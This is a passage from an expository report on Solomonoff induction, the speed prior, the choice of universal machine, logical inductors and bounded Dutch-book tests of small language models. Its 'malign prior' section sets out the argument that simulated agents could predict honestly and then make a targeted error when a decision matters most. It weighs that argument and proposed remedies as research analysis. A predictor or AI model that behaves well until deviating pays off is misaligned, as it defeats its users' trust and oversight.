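| M without the programs that stop printing | not limit-computable | not limit-computable |

The entries in the last row hold for some universal machines, and this report leaves open whether they hold for all. The version in that row looks like the cleanest of the three because it removes the cause of the missing probability. But finding out whether a program prints forever is harder than finding out whether it prints one more bit. Leike and Hutter build a universal machine on which certain programs print forever only if every search in an infinite series succeeds, and in general no computable sequence of estimates converges to the right answer about whether they all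 do.

They also show that M's forecasts are not lower semicomputable. The proof uses sequences in which every bit appears twice in a row. If the forecasts were lower semicomputable, one could define a hypothesis ν that uses M's forecast for the first bit of each pair and assigns probability 1 to the second bit being a copy. M would have to dominate ν, so M(x)/ν(x) would stay above a positive constant. On a string made of pairs, this ratio is the product of M's forecasts for the copied bits. But there is a sequence of pairs on which M's forecast for the copied bit falls below some fixed number less than 1 infinitely often, so the product tends to zero, which is a contradiction.

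In practice, any estimate of a forecast may need revision. After a century of computing, a short program may finally print the data followed by a 0 and lower the forecast. A year later, another may raise it again. The agent AIXI is even harder to compute, and Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that its basic form is not limit-computable.

### Charging for time

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior makes slow programs less likely. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) describes the penalty as the logarithm of a program's running time, added to its length. In a simple version, a program's weight is therefore 2^(−length) divided by the number of steps it needs to print the data. A 100-bit program that takes 2^40 steps, about a trillion, counts as 140 bits, the same as a 130-bit program that takes 2^10 steps.

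This change makes the prior computable. Programs that need more than t steps contribute at most 1/t in total, so one can stop each program after t steps and know that the answer is off by at most 1/t.

This weakens the error bound. The limit on wrong guesses in the first n bits is now the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time, rather than the length alone. For a 100-bit program that needs n² steps to print n bits, the limit is about 140 wrong guesses in the first million bits and about 160 in the first billion, which is still excellent. But if the running time doubles with every bit, the limit is 100 + n, which exceeds the number of guesses and so guarantees nothing.

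A cruder method is to give equal weight to all programs of a fixed length that finish within T steps. A commenter on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) defends this kind of cut-off because it keeps an error bound relative to every predictor within the limits. Another commenter objects that time limits usually exclude the true laws of physics, since simulating our universe in full would take far too much computation. The first replies that scientists also predict with approximations that need little computation, rather than by full simulation.

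Putnam's argument applies to all these substitutes, though the sequence that defeats them must take a lot of computation to produce. Computing the diagonal sequence for a predictor with a cut-off requires running the predictor, and hence every program in its mixture. So a time-limited predictor can still learn every pattern that can be computed quickly enough, but not every computable pattern.

### One thousand bits of bad luck

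K and M both depend on the universal machine, but the invariance theorem limits the effect. For any two universal machines U and V,

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c

for every string x, where c is the length of an interpreter for U's programs on V. The predictor built on V therefore gives every string at least 2^(−c) times the probability that the predictor built on U gives it. Both have finite error bounds, but a source that is simple for U may cost c extra bits on V. For a computable sequence without randomness, each extra bit allows one more wrong guess.

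A machine V with c = 1,000 shows how bad this can be. Let U be a sensible universal machine, on which a short program prints 0s forever. V reads its program two bits at a time until it reads a pair other than 11 or has read 500 pairs of 11. If it reads another pair after k pairs of 11, it prints k 0s and then 1s forever. If it reads 500 pairs of 11, it runs U on the rest of the program. V is universal because it can run any program for U after a prefix of 1,000 1s.

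Now let the data be all 0s. After k zeros, for any k below 500, the remaining programs all begin with at least k copies of 11. Three of the four possible next pairs make V print a 1, so the predictor built on V gives a 1 a probability of at least 75% and is wrong 500 times in a row. If V reads single bits instead of pairs, the predictor gives a 1 a probability of at least 50% for 1,000 steps, which allows 1,000 wrong guesses if it resolves ties in favour of 1. After the prefix, only U's programs are left, and the predictors built on U and V agree exactly from then on.

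Whether 1,000 errors matter depends on how much data there is. A video camera produces that many bits in a fraction of a second, but a doctor who has seen twenty patients could be wrong about every one of them without reaching 1,000 errors.

Neth connects the problem with Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". An emerald is grue if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it yet. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colours for the next one. Green has the shorter description in ordinary languages, but grue has the shorter one on a "gruesome" machine. Long-run agreement between machines doesn't settle which prediction is more reasonable today.

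Hutter and Rathmanner reply by considering natural machines, which can interpret one another with short programs. This excludes V, but only on an informal understanding of "natural". *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) calls the choice of machine a big open question and mentions a 2010 attempt by Müller, but says no answer is in sight.

A better defence uses the bound that applies after data x have arrived, which depends on K(μ|x) instead of K(μ). If x contains an interpreter for a sensible language, a program on the odd machine can copy the interpreter instead of spelling it out. This removes most of the extra thousand bits, provided that copying doesn't itself require a long program on that machine. The defence works for a predictor whose data include a library of text, but not for one whose data are only twenty coin tosses.

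### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Sterkenburg thinks that Solomonoff induction's error bound does not justify a preference for simple hypotheses, because the bound follows from dominance alone. The choice of machine adds to the difficulty, since every mixture with computable weights is the Solomonoff prior M of some universal machine. You can therefore choose any positive, computable starting weights and then construct a machine on which they count as simplicity weights.

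Rathmanner and Hutter answer that M loses little against any other reasonable set of weights. This holds only up to a constant, and the two sides disagree about how large that constant is.

Troiani and Murfet (2026) show in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* that part of M's preference for simplicity doesn't depend on the machine. They consider ordinary statistical models, which are families of distributions with adjustable parameters and a prior over the parameter values. For each computable model that meets some regularity conditions, they construct one machine that prints random data with almost the same probabilities as the model. The machine picks a region of parameter values at random and gradually narrows it, quickly enough that the logarithm of its step-t probability is off by at most 1/t². These errors sum to at most π²/6 over an infinite run, so the machine's probability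 for any string is within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's.

Since M's sum includes this machine, M's total logarithmic loss exceeds the model's by at most a constant. After n observations, the model's loss exceeds that of the best parameter values by λ ln n, apart from a smaller term. The learning coefficient λ is an effective count of parameters, and for regular models it is half the actual number. For a regular model with ten parameters and a million observations, λ ln n is 5 × 13.8 = 69 nats, or about 100 bits.

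The term λ ln n is the same on every universal machine, and only the constant for the length of the model's description changes. But a constant of 1,000 bits is ten times the total extra loss from learning ten parameters from a million observations. The result is also only an upper bound on M's loss. A quite different program may predict the same data much better, so M may not end up giving the most weight to models with a small learning coefficient.

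### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff induction answer the charge that the choice of machine is subjective by arguing that all versions of M agree in the long run. Any two versions dominate each other, so by a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event shrinks to zero, with probability 1. Defenders answer the charge that M is incomputable by arguing that programs can approximate it. Neth objects that these two replies don't work together.

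Any approximation usable for decisions must be computable, so by Putnam's argument it gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Another approximation may give probability zero to a different one. Neither then dominates the other, so the theorem that would guarantee their agreement does not apply.

More evidence can make two predictors disagree more. This can happen between Laplace's rule and a mixture that puts half its weight on Laplace's rule and half on "0 and 1 alternate forever". If the data are 010101…, the mixture soon becomes nearly certain of the next bit, while Laplace's rule stays near 50%. The mixture's probability that the alternation will never end tends to 1, while Laplace's rule always gives this probability 0. These are toy predictors, but Neth's argument assumes only that an approximation is a computable probability measure. He cites a general theorem that Nielsen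 and Stewart proved in 2018. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to their disagreement growing to the maximum.

If one admitted only approximations that rule out exactly the same things, they would all miss some of the same computable patterns, and the theory would rest on an assumption about the world that it was designed to avoid. One could also say that M represents one's real beliefs and that the approximations are just tools for calculating and reporting them. But Neth doubts that a physical being can hold an incomputable prior in any sense, since its behaviour can only reflect something computable.

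The dilemma removes the guarantee that a usable method would bring all reasoners to agree on any computable source, wherever they start. It doesn't show that approximations disagree in ordinary cases. If two approximations both give positive weight to the actual source, both will converge to it and so to each other. Lasting disagreement requires a source that at least one of them has excluded. If the limits on length and running time are generous, the excluded sources are all very long or very slow to compute.

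### The argument that M is malign

Some programs in the mixture simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of them. Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that such beings could gain control over M's predictions, and Xu's essay works out the steps. The argument's conclusion, which rests on five premises, is that M is "malign", meaning that someone who relied on it for important decisions would be open to manipulation.

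1. M penalises long programs but not slow ones, so simulating a universe can be cheap.
2. Some short programs simulate universes in which beings with goals evolve.
3. Some of these beings want to influence M's users in other universes, and can work out how.
4. Programs that output the beings' predictions have at least as much weight as the programs that predict honestly.
5. The beings can predict correctly for as long as it suits them, then make an error at the moment when it pays.

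The opening premise follows from the definition of M. Xu lists four things a program could simulate to predict what a person will type next: the person and her surroundings, the whole Earth, our universe from its beginning, or a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. The larger simulations take far longer to run but may have shorter programs, because the early universe is easier to describe than the present state of the Earth.

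Xu supports the claim about evolved beings with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules and can produce very complicated patterns. He allows about 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for a method of reading out a cell, then rounds up to 16 bytes. He estimates that specifying a universe with goal-directed inhabitants takes 10 to 1,000 bytes. The 4-byte figure for the rules comes from the most favourable of several programming languages, and others need up to 96 bytes. Nobody has shown that an 8 × 8 starting pattern could grow into intelligent life. But Xu estimates that the data available at an important decision contain at least a million bytes of information, so his argument can hold even if his estimate for the universe is a hundred times too low.

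### Would anyone bother?

A being that discovers simple laws in its own universe can infer that programs simulating that universe carry a lot of weight in M. It can then look for an output channel, a feature of its world that a short program might read out as a string of bits. Xu gives an example in which we are the beings: a program simulates our universe and, each hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon. We could change that program's output by moving iron.

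The being must also choose whom to influence. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like?* suggests that it would sample civilisations at random and find the data to which they apply Solomonoff induction. It would then favour the cases where its own universe has a high prior probability and where a corrupted prediction would be worth most to it.

This is an enormous amount of work for an unusual goal. Wyeth suspects that caring about influence over other mathematically possible universes rests on a philosophical mistake. The simulations would also use computing power that the beings could devote to something they value in their own universe. Xu replies that the computing power needed is roughly fixed, while the number of possible targets is very large. Another objection is that beings with opposite goals would cancel each other out. Xu answers that this need not happen,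 because weight falls exponentially with complexity, so the simplest universe whose beings want such influence may outweigh the rest. Even a hundred rivals of equal weight could each act with a probability of 1%.

In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that the beings could control the prior. They would need to understand it well enough to do so, using less computing power than its user needs to run it. A reply in the same discussion holds that such gaps are common, since algorithms for the same problem often differ hugely in efficiency. That is a reasonable answer if the target is an approximation of M, but the position is less clear for M itself. Beings in a computable universe can't compute M any more than we can, so they would have to reason about it abstractly, and nobody knows how much control that would give them.

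### Which program is shorter?

The argument depends mostly on the premise about weight. Suppose someone uses M to predict the output of a camera. An honest program has to describe the laws of physics, the starting conditions of our universe, and the camera's location. The laws of physics don't favour a camera over the inside of a star or a dust cloud as the source of the data, so specifying a camera on one particular planet takes many bits.

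Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, compares this with a universe that has the same physics but different starting conditions, and whose inhabitants run trillions of copies of our world. The physics takes equally long to describe in both cases, so any difference in length comes from specifying the starting conditions and from pointing to the camera in one case or to one of the copies in the other.

The manipulators may have the shorter pointer, because they only simulate places where somebody makes decisions. They can also concentrate on users whose universal machine makes the manipulators' own universe look simple. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these give the manipulators an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. An honest program could also search for places where someone relies on M for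 an important decision, but its code would have to define "important", while the manipulators can work out what it means by thinking.

All these numbers are guesses, as Xu mostly admits, and nobody has calculated how many bits either pointer needs. Wyeth finds it unclear which side wins, and adds that the manipulators' universe must be simple, evolve life fairly quickly and have a great deal of computing power. If intelligent life took too long to appear, a program would need extra bits to specify when to start reading.

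Xu also considers the objection that a predictor that behaves well and then turns hostile must be longer than one that simply behaves well. The extra length would be needed only if the switch were written into the program. The program contains only physics and a starting pattern, and the beings that evolve in it decide when to deviate.

### A mistake at the right moment

If the manipulators' program is 20 bits shorter than the honest one, it has about a million times as much weight for as long as both predict correctly. When the manipulators' program then predicts a false bit, M gives the true bit a probability of about one in a million. Their program drops out of the mixture once the true bit is observed, but the user may already have acted on the forecast. If their program is instead 20 bits longer, M gives the false bit a probability of only about one in a million, and little harm is done.

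The error bound still allows serious errors. For a deterministic source with a 1,000-bit program, M's total logarithmic loss is at most 1,000 bits. Assigning a probability of one in a million to the true bit adds about 20 bits of loss, so 50 such errors would fit within the limit. Unlike ordinary sources of error, the beings in this argument have a reason to cause these errors when the stakes are highest.

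Commenters on Wyeth's post disagreed about this. One argued from the error bound that a time-limited inductor would predict well. Another replied that a program with its own goals could make far fewer errors than the bound allows and choose when to make them. This commenter said they might pay $400 for a post explaining why the bound rules this out.

The threat weakens over time. A hypothesis that includes an intervention must specify when it happens, and only a few moments have short descriptions. Wyeth concludes that possible interventions become rare and that M's predictions should eventually reflect that nobody is intervening. But this may take a long time, because the complexity of a date grows very slowly, and the moments that matter to a decision-maker may be among those with short descriptions.

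### Is it an error to believe this?

Wyeth used to reject the argument for a different reason. He thought that if M's probabilities are sensible and give serious weight to M being in a simulation, then perhaps ours should too, and there is no attack. He partly changed his mind because M's hypotheses never describe M as part of the world. We know that whatever makes inferences about our universe is inside it, in a brain or a machine. M doesn't take this into account, so it treats receiving data from a robot's camera as a remarkable coincidence and gives undeserved credit to hypotheses that explain it. Wyeth compares this to arguing "I think, therefore God exists", on the grounds that a universe made by a thinking being is more likely to contain me. Overall, he still guesses that M is probably not malign in practice.

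Others think the danger does not depend on Solomonoff induction. David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) replaces it with a more general argument about simulations. Vanessa Kosoy, in a review posted under Xu's essay, argues that the danger arises for any reasoner that prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and is clever enough to work out which kinds of beings simple universes tend to contain. In reply, a commenter questions whether a sensible reasoner would ever be 95% sure of such speculation. Kosoy answers that it would if the simulation hypothesis explained precise constants of physics that nothing else could explain.

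The proposed remedies address different premises. A speed prior penalises a simulation of 2^100 steps by 100 bits, which could be enough to eliminate universes that need billions of years to evolve intelligent life. Xu reports Evan Hubinger's counter-argument that a fast program might itself search for another program to make its predictions, and that the program it finds could have goals. One could also pick the universal machine at random, using obscure historical details that would take a lot of computation to simulate. The manipulators could then no longer target users whose machine favours them, and would lose the 20 to 30 bits they gain by doing so. Kosoy expects that a robust defence would need hypotheses that describe a world with the reasoner in it, not just a stream of observations.

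## How a logical inductor sets its prices

Logical induction drops Solomonoff induction's assumption that the reasoner is logically omniscient. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as market prices and requires that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits at those prices while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues call this requirement the logical induction criterion and give an algorithm that satisfies it.

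### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

Traders buy and sell shares in the sentences of a formal language, such as that of Peano arithmetic. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence, and must buy or sell as many shares at that price as anyone wants. A market is a computable sequence of these price lists, P₁, P₂, P₃, … In the algorithm described below, only finitely many prices differ from zero each day, so a program can print the whole list. The prices reflect only what the reasoner has worked out by that day.

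New knowledge comes from a deductive process, a growing finite list of proved sentences. In the standard example, the list Dₙ for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Logical induction aims to reach good prices much earlier than a reasoner that just copies this list and raises the price of each theorem to $1 when its proof appears.

The theory uses worlds to value shares before anyone knows which sentences are true. A world labels every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and handles "and", "or" and "not" correctly. A plausible world can be badly wrong about arithmetic. For example, some plausible worlds make 1 + 1 = 2 false until a proof of it appears. But no plausible world makes both a sentence and its negation true. For any finite set of sentences, a program can check which combinations of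 truth values are still plausible.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the input as a series of messages such as "#8517 is false" or "#92305 or #19666 is true", where each number stands for a sentence that the reasoner treats as indivisible. The reasoner gets no other information about what the sentences mean.

### Traders

A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n lists finitely many sentences, each with a formula that calculates how many shares to buy from the prices up to and including that day's. A negative number means a sale, and traders can sell shares they don't own. The formulas can use prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and the reciprocal 1/max(1, x), which avoids division by zero. All these operations are continuous, so a tiny change in prices never causes a jump in the number of shares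 traded.

If a strategy orders x shares of φ on day n, the trade is x · (φ − Pₙ(φ)), which records the shares and the cash paid for them. Suppose φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30 cents. Buying 3 shares of φ and selling 2 of ψ costs a net 60 cents, so the trade is −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ. Its value is $2.40 in a world where only φ is true and −$0.60 in a world where both are false.

The criterion considers only efficiently computable traders. A trader is efficiently computable if some program writes out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The sentences it trades may be about computations that take far longer.

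A trader can make money without predicting whether any sentence is true. For instance, one strategy buys the cheaper of φ and "not not φ" and sells the more expensive one, in an amount equal to the price difference. If the prices are 40 and 50 cents, it buys a tenth of a share for 4 cents and sells a tenth for 5 cents. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps 1 cent whether or not φ is true. Garrabrant and colleagues see this as an important difference from Solomonoff's approach, in which every hypothesis has to predict the data. A trader can improve the prices by correcting one kind of inconsistency and ignoring everything else.

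### Exploitation

After n days, a trader's holdings are the sum of its trades T₁ + … + Tₙ, and each world W gives this sum a value in dollars. The definition of exploitation looks at all the values that were plausible at the time:

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1 and W is plausible on day n }.

The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above, meaning that the trader's plausible losses are limited but its plausible gains are not.

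Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the lowest plausible value of the trader's holdings, net of their cost, is −$4.50, on day 9. From day 10 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the holdings are worth a net $5 on day 10, $50 on day 100, and so on. The trader exploits the market because its plausible losses never exceed $4.50 while its gains grow without limit.

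A trader can also exploit the market using sentences that nobody will ever prove. Garrabrant and colleagues take two sentences φ and ψ that have no proof, although "φ or ψ" does. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents each and 10 of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total.

| World | Value of the shares | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| both false | $0 | −$5 |
| only φ true | $10 | $5 |
| only ψ true | $10 | $5 |
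| both true | $20 | $15 |

Once the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, the world in the first row is no longer plausible, and the portfolio is worth at least $5 net in every remaining world. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase every day and exploit the market. Because portfolios are valued by their worth in plausible worlds, traders can gain by spotting that two prices are inconsistent, even if neither sentence ever pays out.

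A trader can exploit the market without being guaranteed a profit. Suppose φ is independent of the axioms, so on every day it is true in some plausible worlds and false in others. Suppose also that its price is 50 cents on day 1 and halves each day. A trader who buys one share a day spends less than $1 in total, yet after 1,000 days is ahead by more than $999 in the worlds where φ is true. This counts as exploitation, although no proof will ever show that the trader was right. If the price stayed at 50 cents, buying a share a day would not exploit the market, because the possible losses would grow as fast as the possible gains.

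A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. This criterion is much weaker than the classical ban on Dutch books, because a logical inductor can lose any finite amount and still satisfy it. Eells's bookie makes 90 cents because he has calculated a digit of π and his customer hasn't. Doing this once does not exploit the market; he would need an efficient method of finding profitable bets again and again. A trader who makes a million dollars in the first year and nothing afterwards doesn't exploit the market either, so the criterion allows absurd prices in that year.

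### Why traders must respond continuously

A sentence's price on a given day depends on the traders' orders, and those orders depend on the price. For some sentences, no price is consistent with the orders it produces unless the orders vary continuously with the price. Gödel's methods provide an example, because the market is computable and arithmetic can therefore describe its prices. The example is a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price that day is below 50 cents.

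Suppose a sentence χ is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, and a trader buys a share of χ if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. If the price is 30 cents, χ is true, so the trader pays 30 cents for a share worth $1. If the price is 50 cents, χ is false, so the trader receives 50 cents for a worthless share. The trader makes at least 50 cents at every possible price. If there were a new sentence of this kind each day, the trader could exploit any market.

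A continuous trader can't switch from buying to selling so abruptly. It might buy one share at any price up to 49 cents and sell one at any price from 51 cents, with its order falling steadily from 1 to −1 in between. At exactly 50 cents it doesn't trade, so it makes no profit even though χ is false. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the continuity rule as giving traders only finite-precision access to prices, since a small enough change in price hardly changes their orders. Continuity also lets a logical inductor hold stable beliefs about its own prices, so the prices of sentences like χ converge to 50 cents.

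### Prices that leave a trader nothing to gain

The algorithm has three parts. One of them, MarketMaker, takes a single trading strategy and finds prices at which that strategy makes almost no profit. It receives the whole strategy before setting prices, including how the orders would respond to any possible prices.

To show that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule for adjusting prices. For each sentence φ in the strategy,

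new price = old price + number of shares ordered at the old prices,

except that the rule replaces anything below 0 by 0 and anything above 1 by 1. If the strategy involves k sentences, a list of prices is a point in a k-dimensional cube, and the rule maps this cube to itself. The rule is continuous because the strategy is. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged.

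At that point, the strategy buys a sentence only if its price is already $1, since otherwise the rule would raise the price. Similarly, it sells a sentence only if the price is $0. Neither trade can make a profit, so the day's trade gains nothing in any world, plausible or not.

For example, suppose one trader orders 3 × (0.8 − p) shares of a sentence at price p, and another orders 0.2 − p. Together they order 2.6 − 4p shares, which is zero at p = 0.65. This price is the average of 0.8 and 0.2, with three times as much weight on 0.8. At that price the first trader buys 0.45 shares and the second sells 0.45, so whatever one gains the other loses.

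Applying the adjustment rule repeatedly doesn't always find the fixed point. Starting from 0.6 in this example, the price goes to 0.8, then 0.2, and then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. MarketMaker therefore uses a brute-force search. On day n, it goes through all finite lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the strategy gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. It needs this small tolerance because the exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers. The tolerances ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … add up to $1, so the strategies that MarketMaker receives can never gain more than $1 in total.

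### Combining all the traders

MarketMaker can set prices that a given trader can't exploit, but a logical inductor's prices must hold up against infinitely many traders. Combining them all into a single trader and giving that to MarketMaker isn't enough, because one trader's losses could hide another's gains. If one makes a dollar a day and another loses a dollar a day, the combination makes nothing, so MarketMaker won't adjust the prices to stop the first trader's gains.

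The second part, Budgeter, prevents this. It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, and reduces each trade so that the trader can't lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. Suppose the budget is $5, the trader's past trades have lost $3 in some plausible world, and today's trade could lose another $4 there. Only $2 is left, so Budgeter halves the trade. If several worlds require a reduction, it applies the largest one. If the original trader's losses have already reached the budget in a world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter stops all its trades permanently.

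Budgeter sometimes stops a trader that would have succeeded. The trader that bought "1 + 1 = 2" every day was $4.50 down in the worst plausible world just before the proof appeared. With a budget of $3, Budgeter would stop it after six days, but with a budget of $5 it would not interfere. By definition, any trader that exploits the market has a limit on its possible losses, so some budget is large enough that Budgeter never stops it. Because this budget isn't known in advance, the algorithm includes every trader with every whole-dollar budget.

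The third part, TradingFirm, adds up all these copies. It needs a list of the efficiently computable traders, but no algorithm can determine in general whether a program runs in polynomial time. The standard solution is to pair every program with every polynomial and use the polynomial as a time limit. A program that hasn't produced a valid strategy within the limit makes no trade that day. The resulting list includes every efficiently computable trader.

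On day n, TradingFirm uses only the first n traders, with one copy of each trader for every budget. It multiplies the trades of trader k's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b), so the weights of all copies of all traders sum to 1. There are infinitely many budgets, but those above a certain size no longer restrict a trader's trades, so a program can compute the sum of the weighted trades.

On each day of the complete algorithm, TradingFirm produces a combined strategy, and MarketMaker then sets prices at which this strategy gains almost nothing. To see why no trader can exploit these prices, consider trader k with budget b, and let X be its worth in some plausible world.

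- The other copies together can lose at most $2, which is the sum of b · 2^(−k−b) over all traders and budgets. So the firm is worth at least 2^(−k−b) · X − 2.
- MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gain below $1.

Putting the two together gives 2^(−k−b) · X − 2 < 1, so

X < 3 · 2^(k+b).

Trader 10 with a budget of $5, for instance, can never be worth more than 3 × 2^15 = $98,304. If an efficiently computable trader exploited the market, the value of one of its budgeted copies would grow without limit, contradicting the bound on that copy. Trader k starts only on day k, but the argument still holds because the days it misses change its total by a finite amount.

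The deductive process affects prices only through Budgeter, since MarketMaker treats all worlds alike. When a proof of a sentence appears, worlds where the sentence is false stop being plausible. Traders who bought the sentence can no longer lose money on it, so Budgeter stops limiting how much of it they buy. Traders who sold it have now definitely lost money on it, and Budgeter may stop them from trading. The price rises towards $1 because the traders who were right have more influence on it. Bayes' rule has a similar effect in Solomonoff induction, where it shifts weight to the hypotheses that predicted correctly.

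### How slow the algorithm is

Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time for the algorithm. They call it "abysmal" and say it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers. A rough calculation for MarketMaker shows why the algorithm is so slow. With 100 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are more than 10^200 possible price lists, and checking one by brute force means going through about 10^30 combinations of truth values.

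The list of traders causes a further delay. Only n traders are active on day n, and there are about 10^30 different 100-bit programs, each only about a dozen characters of text. In any ordering, therefore, most of these programs join the market after more than 10^29 days. The limit on a trader's winnings also doubles with each place on the list, so for traders this far down it is too large to matter in practice.

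A faster algorithm could reduce the running time only so far, because no logical inductor for Peano arithmetic runs in polynomial time. If one did, a trader could run the same program to find the day's price of the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" before placing its order. It would buy one share if the price was below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. The order would be a fixed number that doesn't respond to prices, so it would still count as continuous. Each bet would eventually gain at least 50 cents. If the trader waited for the deductive process to settle each bet before making the next, it would never have more than 50 cents at risk, and so it would exploit the market.

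It is also impossible to know in general how long to wait for a good price. Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and any margin ε and name a day after which φ's price stays above 1 − ε, provided that φ is a theorem. We could then decide whether φ is a theorem by running two searches at once. The first looks for a proof of φ, and the second looks for a margin ε and a day after its deadline when φ's price is 1 − ε or lower. The second search can succeed only if φ has no proof, and in that case it always does, because φ's price converges to something below $1. Whichever search succeeds therefore shows whether φ is a theorem. No program can decide this for every sentence in a theory like Peano arithmetic, so the deadlines can't be computable.

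There is also no way to focus the algorithm's computation on a particular question. Someone who cares only about Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, still has to run the whole market. It is an open question how the time spent per day trades off against the number of days until prices become accurate.

### Weaker and stronger traders

Limiting traders to polynomial time is convenient but not essential, as Garrabrant and colleagues note in their shorter 2017 paper. Many ways of combining polynomial-time strategies produce another polynomial-time strategy, which simplifies the proofs. The same construction works for any class of continuous traders that a program can list.

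If the market only has to avoid exploitation by traders that run in linear or quadratic time, the result is what the 2016 paper calls a "dumber" inductor, which has a better running time but learns fewer patterns. Suppose the nth sentence in a series takes n² steps to write down. A linear-time trader can't write that sentence down on day n, so nothing forces the market to price it well by then. The search for prices still takes a lot of computation, however simple the traders are.

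At the other extreme, no computable market can withstand every computable trader. The argument about polynomial-time inductors also applies, since a trader with no time limit can compute the day's prices in advance. This is the market version of Putnam's diagonal argument against computable predictors. A logical inductor avoids this problem by taking more time than any of the traders it has to withstand.

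Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest a practical version that would use constant-time and linear-time traders in a limited subject area. An approximate method, such as gradient descent, would find the prices by making many small adjustments. They had not tested whether this version would learn logical patterns well.

### Bounded Dutch books for language models

A much weaker class of traders makes it possible to test real systems. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) considers bets on at most k statements connected by a rule of inference. With k = 2, a trader can bet on a statement and its negation, or on two phrasings of the same claim. With k = 3, it can also use rules such as "if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C". The exploitability Inc_k is the largest profit such a trader can guarantee when it buys and sells at most one share in total.

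If a language model gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5, the trader sells half a share of each. It receives 60 cents and must pay out exactly 50 cents, so it is guaranteed a profit of 10 cents. For any fixed k, a program can find the best bet in polynomial time. Checking that the probabilities are coherent for all combinations of statements is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

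Unlike the logical induction criterion, this measure scores a finite set of beliefs at one moment and involves no learning over time. Dragonevskiy says that a model "understands" a vocabulary to degree (k, ε) if Inc_k is at most ε. That word is too strong, since a model that answers 0.5 to everything passes the test perfectly. Dragonevskiy concedes that a consistent flat-earther would also pass, and treats coherence as necessary but not sufficient for knowledge.

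The study, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested four small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. It read their probabilities from the first token of their answers to yes/no questions in Russian and true/false questions in English.

| Model | Median over the main patterns | Median for negation (Russian / English) | Mean for one claim in both formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.472 / 0.165 | 0.151 |
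| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.177 / 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.038 / 0.105 | 0.064 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.052 / 0.117 | 0.070 |

Dragonevskiy had decided beforehand to treat the problem as negligible if the median over the main patterns was below 0.05, and it was for all four models. The larger numbers for negation and for different formats come from a later analysis of the same data. The 0.472 figure is close to the maximum of 0.5, which a model reaches only by fully accepting, or fully rejecting, both a statement and its negation. The 7-billion-parameter model was most exploitable on comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths, and hardly exploitable on capital cities.

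Low exploitability isn't necessarily a good sign. The same 7-billion-parameter model gave answers close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere, and someone who is certain about everything can satisfy many of the consistency rules without knowing much. These results also depend heavily on the method used to read off the probabilities. Dragonevskiy discarded a first run because an answer option began with the same token as the Russian word for "true", which had reversed some of the answers.

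Dragonevskiy then trained the smallest model with a penalty equal to the trader's profit. In two of the first four runs, the model became consistent but not accurate, either by moving every probability to 0.5 or by giving confident answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts. A logical inductor can't stay in this state permanently, because the deductive process keeps settling bets and so rewards traders who are right. To solve the model's problem, Dragonevskiy added a score for accuracy on statements with known answers.

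Training with both terms reduced the median for negation to 0.0015 over ten runs, compared with 0.282 after ordinary training on facts. The mean for different formats fell from 0.116 to 0.041, and accuracy on new facts was about the same, at 85% against 83%. Training with the accuracy score alone reduced the negation figure to 0.118 but didn't help with different formats, so the improvement on formats came from the trader. With the same settings, one of four runs on the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed.

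According to Dragonevskiy's theory, training against pairs of statements should improve consistency on new pairs but not on groups of three. But it also reduced exploitability on the three-statement rule for comparisons, from 0.0036 in the untrained model to 0.0015, even though training included no bets of that kind. Because exploitability was already so low before training, this is little evidence of how far training against weak traders can protect a model from stronger ones.

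## What follows from being unexploitable

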